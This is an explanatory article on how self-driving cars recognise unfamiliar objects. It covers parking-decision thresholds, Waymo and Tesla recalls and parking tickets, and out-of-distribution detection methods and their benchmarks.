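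The rule for braking at road speed also works at the kerb, where a false alarm means a lost parking space instead of an unnecessary stop. Let p be the probability that the object is a hydrant, and count passing up a legal space as a loss of 1 and blocking a hydrant as a loss of R. The expected loss is p × R from parking and 1 − p from driving on, so driving on is better when p is greater than 1 / (1 + R). If blocking a hydrant is 100 times as bad as losing a space, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

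In the following invented cases, the recogniser's top label is always "mailbox".

| Probability of mailbox | Probability of hydrant | Expected cost of parking | Expected cost of driving on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.997 | Park |
| 98% | 2% | 2 | 0.98 | Drive on |
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 0.6 | Drive on |

A planner that received only the label "mailbox" would park in all three cases, and many recognisers pass on little more than that. A recogniser that reports only each box's top label and discards scores below 0.25, as Ultralytics' software does by default, would leave out a 2% chance of a hydrant. The planner needs the other labels' scores too to apply the 1% threshold.

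The car also needs a calibrated recogniser, meaning that about 2% of the objects given a 2% chance of being a hydrant are hydrants. Suppose the penalty is 100 units for blocking a hydrant and 1 unit for passing up a legal space. If the recogniser gives 1,000 objects a 0.3% chance when 3% of them are hydrants, the car parks every time and blocks 30 hydrants, for a total penalty of 3,000 units. Driving past all 1,000 would have incurred 970. If the recogniser instead reports 3% when the true figure is 0.1%, the car passes up 999 legal spaces, for a penalty of 999 units, to avoid a 100-unit penalty for blocking one hydrant.

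Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes many examples. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 100 objects would still contain no hydrant 37% of the time. The chance of seeing none falls to about 5% at 300 objects.

A recogniser calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose an object's appearance is 20 times as likely for a hydrant as for a mailbox. Where the two are equally common at the kerb, the probability that the object is a hydrant is 20/21, or 95%. Where only one in 10,000 is a hydrant and the rest are mailboxes, the odds are 20 to 9,999, so the probability falls to 0.2% and the car should park. Software could make this correction using local counts of street fixtures, or it could look up hydrants on a map, since their locations are fixed.

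The ratio of 100 is also an assumption, and the right value depends on the stop. If the expected harm grows in proportion to the time a car blocks the hydrant, parking there for ten hours overnight is 300 times as bad as a two-minute drop-off. A ratio of 100 for the drop-off would then become 30,000 for the overnight stop, and the threshold would fall to about 0.003%. A lower ratio might suit a driverless car that could move away when a fire engine arrived.

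Parking fines are a poor estimate of harm. SFMTA's *Fees and Fines* (2026), the price list of San Francisco's transport agency, sets the fine for parking too close to a hydrant at $108 from July 2026, the same as for an expired meter downtown. The fine is $158 for parking in a bicycle lane and $518 for parking in a disabled space without a permit. A planner that weighted errors by these fines would treat blocking a hydrant as no worse than leaving a meter unpaid.

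### The utility pole and its damage score

When a car decides what it may touch, the harm a mistake would do matters as much as its probability. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove through an alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. The poles stood level with the road instead of on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The car hit a pole at 8 mph while pulling over. Nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged.

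Waymo issued a safety recall for 672 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
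4. No other object stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The fourth condition means that a dustbin beside the pole might have prevented the collision, because the car would have steered around the bin.

Waymo has not explained how it calculates the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of the harm that hitting an object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would stop for every plastic bag and pile of leaves. If the planner multiplies the probability that an object is there by the damage from hitting it, a score near zero makes a collision look acceptable even when the object is certain to be there. The perception system must have detected something to score it, so this was probably not a missed detection. The filing does not give the object's label, so the label may have been correct too. The car would still have hit the pole even if the recogniser had identified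 it with a perfectly calibrated probability.

Wooden poles are common, so Waymo's cars must have passed many of them. Most stand behind a kerb, where the map's road edge would keep the car away whatever the damage score was. A faulty score could therefore go unnoticed until a car pulled over in an alley with no such edge. This is an inference from the four conditions, but it would explain why software that had avoided poles for so long hit one at low speed in a simple layout.

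Waymo changed the score through a software update to every affected car between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June all of them were using a map that included the previously missing road edges. Either change alone should have prevented this collision. With both in place, a car is still protected where the map is wrong or where the software misjudges another fixed object.

### Chains and gates

Maps help less with gates, which may be open on one visit and shut on the next. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's cars after reports that they had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles and had apparently broken traffic rules.

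Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions with barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates that happened between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. The safety recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but does not give the number for each cause. Either is plausible for a chain. If a lidar sends out pulses in rows 0.2 degrees apart, the rows are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a level chain 3 centimetres thick can hang between two of them and return nothing. At 8 metres, the rows are less than 3 centimetres apart and at least one should hit the chain. A slow car would still have room to stop, but the software might discard the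 thin line of points as noise. The posts at either end may make a collision more likely, because the gap between them looks like an entrance.

Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on software updates when the inquiry began. On 7 November 2024 it released the update described in the recall, and every car had it by 26 December. The last reported collision happened between those dates, but the filing does not give that car's software version. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

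NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025 without further action. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency cited the safety recalls for the pole and the barriers. The inquiry began with 22 reports, including 17 collisions. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* states that NHTSA had found 367 reports by the end, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. These totals cover every kind of behaviour in the inquiry, not only recognition errors.

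### Tesla's Actually Smart Summon

Actually Smart Summon lets a Tesla owner use a phone app to call the car across a car park. The owner watches the car directly or through its cameras in the app, and stops it by letting go of a button. Tesla classifies the feature as Level 2.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 January 2025, after one complaint and at least three press reports of cars that had hit posts or parked vehicles without detecting them. The agency had also received 12 complaints about similar crashes with the older Smart Summon. By the time it closed the inquiry on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2,585,000 cars. Nobody was injured, no airbags deployed, and no cars needed towing.

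NHTSA said incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If there were at least two million sessions, the 159 known incidents amount to fewer than one per 12,000. Tesla itself reported 142 of them. The true rate is probably higher, because an owner who scrapes a bollard may not report it to Tesla or the government.

The cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked alongside and short bollards, usually early in a session. NHTSA concluded that in almost all cases the system or the user had failed to fully detect the surroundings or respond to them. It did not separate system failures from user failures.

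The position of the cameras may help explain the crashes into bollards, although NHTSA does not mention it. If a camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and the front edge of the bonnet is 1.6 metres ahead of it and 0.9 metres high, the camera's lowest line of sight drops 0.5 metres in every 1.6. A bollard half a metre tall would then be hidden if it stood less than about 1.3 metres beyond the bonnet. A moving car could store the position of a bollard it detected earlier. A car that has just started up may have no earlier detections to use, which would fit with the crashes that happened early in a session. Other cameras on the car may cover part of this gap.

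Users had little chance to correct such mistakes. A car moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels 1.4 metres if the user takes one second to notice the danger and release the button. The next parked car is often closer than that. NHTSA also found that users relying on the app did not have a complete view around the car.

In two crashes in snowy car parks, snow wholly or partly covered the forward cameras. The software did not recognise that the cameras were blocked, and the cars drove into parked vehicles. The users could see the obstruction in the app but did not stop the cars. In another case, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not intervene.

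Tesla responded with six software updates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 (two updates) | Better detection of blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Fewer undetected blockages from snow or condensation |
| 6 February 2025 | An improved occupancy network, for gates that move |
| 20 November 2025 | Additional object detections from a separate neural network |

An occupancy network estimates which parts of the space around the car are solid, so it can detect a gate arm even if it has no label for one. Tesla later added detections from a separate network, which suggests that its engineers saw room for improvement, but NHTSA gives no crash counts from before and after each update. The agency closed the inquiry without a safety recall because incidents were rare and minor, but said that the closure was not a finding that the feature had no safety defect.

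### Robotaxi parking tickets in San Francisco

Collision records leave out the first two rows of the error table, in which the car stops in the wrong place or drives past the right one without hitting anything. Parking tickets cover some of the wrong stops. Gazetteer SF obtained the city's figures on Waymo's tickets for its article *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, with fines of $65,065. It received 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, and the fines for the 2025 and 2026 tickets came to $957,008.

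The fleet's growth can account for only part of the rise in Waymo's parking tickets, though Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) treats it as the main cause. Waymo had just over 300 cars in 2024, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Slapped With 589 Parking Tickets In San Francisco Last Year*, and more than 1,200 in the Bay Area by 2026. The fleet therefore grew about fourfold, while the yearly rate of tickets grew about thirteenfold. Each car may have made more trips or worked on busier streets, or the city may have enforced its rules more strictly.

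In the recent figures, the largest group of tickets (2,038) was for stopping in stands, which the city reserves for buses and other specific vehicles. Electrek also lists tickets for prohibited zones, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bicycle lanes. The pattern was different in 2024, with 138 tickets for street cleaning, 124 for obstructing traffic, 77 for prohibited parking and 74 for double parking, according to Jalopnik.

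None of these breakdowns includes a figure for hydrants. The city could probably supply one, because the SFMTA price list has a separate entry for hydrant violations, under the same section number as the state law. That figure might be too low, though, because parking at a red kerb has its own entry and carries the same $108 fine. An officer who found a car beside a hydrant on a red kerb might record only the red-kerb violation.

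### Two counts for Austin

Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reports that driverless cars received 21 parking citations in Austin, Texas, between November 2024 and the end of May 2026. Waymo received 20 of them, mostly for parking in tow-away zones or not paying meters, and Amazon's Zoox received one. The city issues about 210,000 parking citations a year to all vehicles.

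About a month later, *The Wall Street Journal* used city records to report a much higher count for Waymo alone. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) gives the total as 83 citations and $9,325 in fines since 2024, with 64 violations in tow-away zones. *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* (Dnistran) lists 63 for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters, nine for double parking and one, with a $519 fine, for stopping in a disabled space, for a total of 86. Dnistran describes the 83 citations as the ones Waymo had paid, with another $1,892 outstanding, which would explain why the categories add up to more than 83.

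June and July alone are unlikely to account for the gap between 20 and 83 if the earlier rate of about one a month continued. The city may have searched its records differently for the two requests. Neither count has a category for hydrants, and both are small for a fleet of about 200 cars.

### Recognition or the stopping decision

A ticket records where the car stopped, but not what caused it to stop there. The recogniser may have missed or misread a sign. The software may have identified the sign correctly but lacked the local rule, as the models in GeoDrive-Bench often did. Or the planner may have selected the stop even though the system had identified it as illegal.

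Waymo's explanation suggests that many of the violations are deliberate. The company told The Washington Times (2025) that most happen around drop-offs, when a car may use a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Carscoops' *Waymo Robotaxis Racked Up 589 Parking Tickets In A Year* quotes a spokesman who said that the cars are designed to take "the safest action available" and can recognise parking spaces. In the earlier calculation, a busy road or a long walk makes driving on less favourable, so an illegal stop can be the better option even if the car has recognised everything correctly.

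Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, defends Waymo's illegal stops on the ground that San Francisco has almost no legal kerb space close to where passengers want to go. This is a fair point about drop-offs, but it explains less well the street-cleaning tickets of 2024 and the unpaid meters in Austin, which suggest that the cars were standing or waiting. Illegal parking also affects transit workers. The Washington Times reports that they lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 because Waymo's cars parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles.

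Fines probably have little effect on the choice. Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." The average San Francisco ticket cost Waymo about $115. If one illegal stop in a hundred led to a ticket (an invented rate), the expected fine would be $1.15 per stop, less than many passengers would pay to avoid a long walk.

The same addresses recur in the San Francisco records. Electrek reports 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street, which together make up 15% of the total. Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* describes the concentration of tow-away violations in Austin as a repeatable weakness in how the fleet chooses where to stop, and Popa calls it a system-level bug.

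Repeated tickets at one place are good evidence of a shared cause, but they do not identify it. The planner may accept a particular stand as a drop-off point, the recogniser may always misread the sign beside it, or the map may lack the restriction. Popular places also attract more stops and perhaps more parking officers, so a high ticket count at Fisherman's Wharf need not mean that the cars park worse there.

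To distinguish between these explanations, Waymo would have to compare the labels, map entries and planning penalties that its software used at each stop, much as the NTSB did with Uber's labels in Tempe. If the software recorded a stand correctly and stopped there anyway, training it on more photographs of stands would not prevent further tickets.

A car that passes up a legal space because it mistakes a mailbox for a hydrant gets no ticket, so parking ticket records would not include these errors. Waymo could estimate how often they happen by having people check a sample of the spaces its cars rejected.

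## Detecting that an object is unknown

A recogniser trained on COCO cannot indicate that a pillar box fits none of its labels. Engineers can add this ability by computing a separate unfamiliarity score for each detected object and treating the object as unknown when the score exceeds a threshold. The planner can then use a different rule for unknown objects, such as keeping clear of them or asking a person to identify them. The score must be high for pillar boxes but low for hydrants, including rusty or half-buried ones that look unlike most of the training examples.

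### Three unfamiliarity scores

The simplest score uses the confidence that the recogniser already reports:

unfamiliarity = 1 − (highest softmax probability).

In the earlier example, softmax gave the pillar box 97.3% for "hydrant", so the unfamiliarity score is only 0.027. The score is high when two or more labels fit about equally well, but low when one label fits much better than the others, even if it fits poorly.

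The energy score keeps some of the information that softmax discards. It is

E = −ln[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)],

where s₁ to sₖ are the raw scores, and a higher energy means a less familiar object. For the pillar box, with its raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0, E = −ln(414.5), or −6.03. Subtracting 5 from every raw score leaves the 97.3% unchanged but raises the energy to −1.03, so such an object would count as much less familiar. Energy therefore measures how strongly the labels match overall. It would not help if the pillar box matched "hydrant" as strongly as real hydrants do.

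Distance scores ignore the labels' raw scores and compare the object with the training examples. An inner layer of the network describes each box by a list of numbers, its features. Let z be this list for the new object, μ_c the average list for known type c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a type and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest type is

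d = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, and hydrants average 0 on both, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A pillar box with values of 1 and 0.5 has d = 1²/1² + 0.5²/0.1² = 26. An unusual hydrant with values of 2 and 0.1 has d = 4 + 1 = 5. The hydrant is farther from the average in straight-line distance, but its d is lower because it differs mainly in the first feature, which varies more among hydrants. A related score, k nearest neighbours (KNN), uses the distance to the closest training examples instead of the averages.

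A distance score can only use differences that the chosen layer has kept. Learning to tell hydrants from poles and signs doesn't require a network to represent a letter slot, so that detail may be gone by the last layers.

### FPR95 and the results since 2023

Researchers usually compare these scores by FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means known. They set the threshold so that 95% of known objects pass as familiar, then measure the share of unknown objects that also pass. A perfect score would give 0%, and a random one 95%.

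In the standard test, the known objects come either from PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or from the driving dataset BDD100K. Researchers take the unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages, two large public photo collections, after removing pictures that contain the known types. COCO supplies unfamiliar objects here, unlike in the pillar box example.

*SAFE*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), reported a large improvement on this test. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data and OpenImages as the unknown, FPR95 fell from 48.3% for the best earlier method to 17.7%. With BDD100K, which is closer to driving, as the known data, it fell from 27.2% to 14.0%.

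SAFE adds a small network that takes features from a few layers of an existing recogniser as input. After each of these layers, a step rescales the output using averages from the training data. Unfamiliar objects don't fit those averages and tend to produce abnormally large values. Since the researchers had no unknown objects to train on, they made slight, deliberately disruptive changes to familiar images and trained the small network to tell the altered objects from the originals. In one version, using four well-chosen layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1% on OpenImages, compared with 26.7% for all 60.

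In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) reran SAFE and the older scores on one recogniser and compared them with their own method, PLUM. The table gives FPR95 in per cent; lower is better.

| Score | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
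| Highest softmax probability | 72 | 75 | 81 | 79 |
| Energy | 57 | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97 | 98 | 57 | 59 |
| KNN | 60 | 61 | 43 | 39 |
| SAFE | 51 | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| PLUM | 44 | 29 | 24 | 14 |

On driving data, the softmax score accepts about four in five unknown objects as known. SAFE and PLUM accept far fewer, but their similar results suggest that FPR95 on driving data has improved little since 2023 for methods that use only the recogniser's own features. PLUM leads on a broader measure, the probability that a randomly chosen known object looks more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. With BDD100K and OpenImages, PLUM reached 97.5% and SAFE 95.3%.

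The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on PASCAL-VOC. Lee and colleagues found that distance scores can fail because of the choice of layer and because the features change with the size of the box and with whether the edge of the image cuts it off. PLUM therefore uses the last layer before the parts of the network that only detect known types, and it compares each box only with known boxes of similar size and position. On PASCAL-VOC, a distance taken from a late layer with one threshold for all boxes scored 58.5% on the broader measure. Changing only the layer raised this to 74.2%, changing only the comparison raised it to 65.0%, and changing both raised it to 93.0%.

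A single threshold meant to flag 5% of known boxes in BDD100K as unknown flagged between 0% and 36.6% of them, depending on the group of boxes. Small boxes and those at the edge of the image were flagged most often. A distant car makes a small box, and a car alongside is often cut off by the edge, so a threshold that looks acceptable on average could repeatedly flag ordinary vehicles in the same positions. PLUM kept the share flagged in each group between 2.6% and 5.8%.

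Objects that closely resemble a known type are still hard to detect as unknown. PLUM flagged a giraffe that the recogniser had labelled "horse" with 96% confidence, but accepted a zebra as a horse. SAFE accepted an aeroplane labelled as a truck. A pillar box that looks like a hydrant would probably go undetected, as the zebra did.

FPR95 also leaves out objects that the recogniser misses. Wilson and colleagues note that the test discards low-confidence detections before computing the figure. If the recogniser treats a pillar box as background, there is no detection to score, so the failure does not affect FPR95.

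### Five hundred needless flags

The threshold behind FPR95 flags 5% of known objects by definition. Suppose one object in 10,000 on the road is unknown (an invented rate). Among 10,000 objects, the car would flag about 500 ordinary ones and, at best, the single unknown one. With an FPR95 of 14%, it would catch 86% of the unknown objects, which makes about 580 needless flags for each one caught. The probability that a flagged object is really unknown would be

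(0.0001 × 0.86) / (0.0001 × 0.86 + 0.9999 × 0.05) = 0.17%.

Lowering FPR95 does little to reduce the number of needless flags per unknown object caught. Even if FPR95 fell from 14% to zero, that number would still be 500, because the threshold would still reject 5% of known objects.

False alarms outnumber correctly flagged unknown objects even in the standard test, where unknown objects are much more common than on a road. Lee and colleagues evaluated 206,339 detections of known objects from BDD100K and 1,312 detections of unknown objects from OpenImages. At the FPR95 threshold, PLUM would wrongly flag about 10,300 of the known objects and correctly flag about 1,130 of the unknown ones, a ratio of about nine to one.

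If one object in 10,000 is unknown, the car can wrongly flag only about one known object in 10,000 for half of its flags to be correct. The threshold would have to accept 99.99% of known objects, and a score that works well when the threshold accepts 95% may catch few unknown objects at 99.99%. FPR95 doesn't measure performance at this stricter threshold.

Testing the stricter setting also takes more data. PLUM ranks each object among n known reference boxes of similar size and position, and its output is

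u = (1 + number of reference boxes that look at least as unfamiliar) / (n + 1).

With n reference boxes in a group, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so flagging only the most unfamiliar 0.01% requires about 10,000 reference boxes per group. These boxes should also come from the conditions in which the car drives, because the guarantee on needless flags assumes that reference boxes and new boxes are interchangeable. A car that moves from Phoenix to London, for example, would need new reference boxes.

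Combining several frames could help. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged needlessly, requiring flags in three frames in a row would reduce that chance to 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same oddly painted van appears in successive frames. Lee and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over video as future work.

### Known objects among the unknown

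The standard test's unknown data wrongly includes some images with known objects. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, ran a recogniser with more than 500 object types on all 1,852 OpenImages photographs in that data and found known objects, such as cars, in 104 of them. These known objects made up about 13% of the objects that the tested recognisers detected in the set.

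A filter that correctly accepts one of these cars as a car is marked wrong, because the test counts everything in the picture as unknown. When He and colleagues removed the faulty images, FPR95 fell by 9.9 percentage points with PASCAL-VOC as the known data and by 5.6 points with BDD100K. They measured these drops on their own filters, so the correction for SAFE or PLUM may differ. An error of several points matters more now that the best results are near 14% than when they were near 50%.

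Conversely, some test images meant to contain only known objects contain unknown ones. Using the same method, He and colleagues estimated that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC ones contained at least one object outside the listed types. The PASCAL-VOC images included penguins and camels. If a recogniser labels a camel as a horse and the filter flags it, the test counts the flag as an error. The threshold then has to be looser to accept 95% of the "known" objects, so more unknown objects get through.

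Both of these faults make the filters look worse than they are, but another makes them look better. The known and unknown pictures come from different collections, so a filter can partly separate them by style or scenery instead of by the object. Lee and colleagues tested for this by scoring background patches with no detected object. A filter that relied only on objects would separate the two sets of patches no better than chance (50%). PLUM stayed within 6 points of that in three of the four comparisons but reached 73.5% with PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages. On a real street, the pillar box and the hydrants share the same camera, weather and background, so a filter would lose this advantage.

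### The 88% cut in false detections

He and colleagues also tried to train the recogniser not to draw boxes around unknown objects. They collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known types but don't belong to them. They used a language model to generate the categories, which people then checked. The researchers trained a YOLOv10 recogniser further on its original data plus these photographs, treating everything in the new photographs as background. They then added a KNN filter to catch any boxes it still drew around unknown objects.

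They tested the result on two new sets of about 1,000 OpenImages photographs each. One set contained objects similar to the known types, and the other contained less similar ones or no recognisable object. They had removed known objects from both sets by software and by hand, so every box on these photographs was a false detection.

| BDD100K recogniser | Similar objects | Distant objects |
|---|---|---|
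| Original | 708 | 641 |
| With KNN filter only | 297 | 290 |
| With further training only | 145 | 136 |
| With both | 78 | 83 |

Together, the two steps cut false detections by 88%, from 1,349 to 161. The further training lowered accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point. The same approach reduced false detections by 80% to 92% in two other recogniser designs trained on BDD100K.

The 88% was measured on general photographs, not road scenes, although the recogniser was trained for driving. It also counts wrong labels that disappeared, not unknown objects that the system found. Training the recogniser to treat a look-alike as background turns a wrong label into a miss. That is useful when the recogniser would otherwise mistake a horse for a pedestrian, or rule out a parking space because of a pillar box. The car needs another way to detect an unknown object such as a mattress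 in the lane.

### Flagging pixels instead of boxes

Some methods score every pixel, so they can flag an object even when the recogniser has drawn no box around it. They start from a segmentation network, which assigns a type such as "road" or "car" to each pixel, and look for areas that fit none of its types. Two public benchmarks test this on street scenes. Fishyscapes includes a "Static" set, with foreign objects pasted into street photographs, and a set of real photographs from the LostAndFound dataset, which show small objects on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger unusual objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road surface.

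FPR95 means something different in these benchmarks, because the unusual pixels are the "positives". It is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

Recent results on this measure are good. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.9% on the track for larger objects, about the same as an earlier method, Maskomaly. Its method beat Maskomaly on small road obstacles, but a method trained on examples of foreign objects did best overall. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.3% on Fishyscapes Static. Its method scored 98.7% on the broader measure, only 0.4 points above its predecessor, so the pasted-object test can do little to distinguish better methods.

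A rate of 2.9% is still high for a car. In an image of two million pixels with few unusual ones, it means that about 58,000 ordinary pixels are wrongly flagged as unknown, enough to fill a square 240 pixels on a side. Software can discard most of them if they are scattered along kerbs and shadows, but if they form one patch on the road ahead, they look like an obstacle.

Pixel scores also don't show whether a method has found each object. Suppose a fallen sofa covers 9,900 pixels and a brick covers 100. A method that marks the whole sofa and misses the brick has found 99% of the unusual pixels but only half of the objects. *SAFe* (2026), a pixel-labelling method unrelated to the SAFE filter, also reports results on OoDIS, an extension of both benchmarks that labels each unusual object separately. Object-level results are closer to what a planner needs, since the vehicle must avoid small objects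 as well as large ones.

### Finding solid objects without naming them

A car can also detect solid objects without judging whether they are familiar. With lidar, the software first estimates the road surface and removes the points on it. It then groups remaining points that are close together and treats each group as an obstacle, so it needs no training examples of the object. A lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically would place about 150 points on a pillar box 1.6 metres tall and 45 centimetres wide at 20 metres, and about nine at 80 metres.

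The hard part is deciding which points belong to the road. If the software removes everything less than 20 centimetres above its estimate of the surface, it also removes a plank 15 centimetres high. If it assumes a flat road where the surface actually rises by 1%, the road is 20 centimetres above the estimate after 20 metres and may register as an obstacle. Lowering the height limit helps the software detect more low objects but also makes it mistake more of the road for obstacles.

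An occupancy grid combines measurements over time. The software divides the space around the car into cells and keeps the odds that each one is occupied. A lidar return from a cell raises its odds, and a pulse that passes through lowers them:

new odds = old odds × P(measurement if occupied) / P(measurement if empty).

Suppose a return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, and the odds that the cell is occupied start at 1 to 1. After three independent returns, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A single stray return from a raindrop gives only 80%, and later pulses that pass through the cell would lower it. Tesla's occupancy network makes a similar estimate from camera images, but it has to learn how solid objects look, so unfamiliar objects can still make its estimate less accurate.

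These methods give an object's position and size, and its speed if it is tracked, but not what it is likely to do next. A standing child and a litter bin can produce groups of points with similar shapes. Uber's software assumed that "other" objects stay still, which contributed to the crash in Tempe. If a car instead allowed for every unidentified object to start walking, it would slow down for every bin on the pavement. At 1.4 metres per second, an object could be anywhere within 4.2 metres of its starting point after three seconds, which is more than the width of a lane.

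Geometry gives no information about hardness or legal meaning either. A cloud of exhaust can return lidar pulses, and a chain across an entrance may return hardly any. Geometry is therefore most useful as a check on the recogniser:

| Recogniser | Solid object detected | Reasonable interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar label | Yes | Use the label |
| Unfamiliar object | Yes | An unknown obstacle |
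| No box | Yes | An obstacle that the recogniser missed |
| Familiar label | No | Perhaps a reflection, a picture on a van or an object that lidar detects poorly |

### Checking the label with a larger model

Models trained on images and text can recognise far more types of object than a driving label set contains. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses one such model, SAM3, which finds objects from a typed name, to check the recogniser's labels. If the recogniser reports a cow, the system prompts SAM3 to find every cow in the image, and flags the object as unknown if SAM3 finds none in that place. In one example, this exposes an elephant that the recogniser had labelled as a cow. For the pillar box, the system would prompt SAM3 to find fire hydrants, and would flag the box as unknown unless SAM3 also mistook it for a hydrant.

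With BDD100K as the known data, FPR95 was 4.6% for unknown objects from COCO and 5.0% for those from OpenImages. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data, it was 6.6% and 16.5% respectively. These figures are much lower than most of those for PLUM, but they are only roughly comparable because Görnhardt and colleagues used a different recogniser and, for their main results, only the first 200 BDD100K images and the first 400 from each of the other sets.

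With PASCAL-VOC and COCO, the system accepted 3.7% of large unknown objects as known, but 21.7% of small ones. It also did worse on dark objects than on bright ones. Objects with small bounding boxes are often far away, and a fast-moving car most needs early warning of distant objects.

Excluding the recogniser's own running time, the check took about 0.1 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A car at 44 mph travels about 2 metres in that time. RONIN, an earlier method that redraws the object according to its label and compares the result with the original, took at least 0.48 seconds, during which the car would travel more than 9 metres. Both methods may take longer on a car's own computer.

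A busy street would also require more work than the test photographs, most of which produced no label or only one, because SAM3 needs a prompt for each type of object the recogniser reports. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking at most the three types with the lowest average confidence in each image and accepting the rest. A pillar box labelled as a fire hydrant with a confidence of 0.81 could then go unchecked because the recogniser was less sure about nearby bicycles, pedestrians and signs.

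The test setup also assumes that known and unknown objects never share a photograph, but on a street, a real hydrant may stand beside the pillar box. The system counts a label as confirmed if the overlap between SAM3's box and the recogniser's box is at least 20% of the total area they cover, so an overlapping hydrant could confirm the wrong label. A 10% threshold scored slightly better in the test, but the researchers chose 20%, partly to reduce this risk.

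SAM3 confirms or rejects a label but doesn't supply a better one. A vision-language model could describe the object as "a red British postbox", which the planner needs to know for the parking decision. Such models were noticeably less accurate on out-of-place objects in the 2026 tests by Lin, Bai and colleagues, and they take longer to answer because they produce text word by word. The delay is easier to accept when parking, because a car moving at 8 mph travels 3.6 metres in a one-second wait and can stop until the answer arrives. At road speed, a description is more useful for deciding how to pass an obstacle than for deciding whether to brake.

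### What to do about an unknown object

Most flagged objects need no response, because the car's plan would be the same whatever they were. A car driving past a pillar box on the pavement would take the same path whether the object was a mailbox, a hydrant or something else that stays put. The planner can test this by comparing the paths it would choose under each plausible label. The car needs to slow down, stop or request help only when the paths differ.

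Each slowdown for an object flagged as unknown causes only a short delay, but false alarms add up. Driving 100 metres at 20 mph instead of 30 takes about 4 seconds longer and gives the sensors more time to measure whether the object moves. If a car passes 2,000 known objects an hour (an invented figure) and wrongly flags 5% of them as unknown, it will slow down 100 times and lose more than 6 minutes in every hour. Drivers behind it will also have to react each time, and one might fail to do so.

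The car should stop when the object may be in its path and it can't pass the object safely. Stopping is a poor default, though, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. At road speed, the car should brake gently at first if there is room, then harder if the evidence for stopping grows.

A remote human can recognise a postbox at a glance, but the answer would reach the car too late to prevent a collision. If the answer takes 20 seconds, a car travelling at 44 mph covers nearly 400 metres in that time. Remote help therefore suits cars that have already stopped or are choosing a place to stop.

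Having people answer the cars' questions also works only if the cars ask rarely. If 1,000 cars each sent 100 questions an hour and each question took 20 seconds to answer, about 556 people would have to answer questions without a break. If the cars asked only about the one flagged object in 50 that affected their plans, about 11 people would be enough. In practice, more people would be needed because questions arrive in bursts. For example, a street festival could put the same strange objects in front of dozens of cars at once.

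When someone identifies an unknown fixed object, the label can be added to the map that all the cars share. A pillar box stays in the same place, so someone has to identify it only once for the whole fleet. The shared map doesn't help with a deer in the road, because each encounter is new and the car has to act before anyone can identify the animal.

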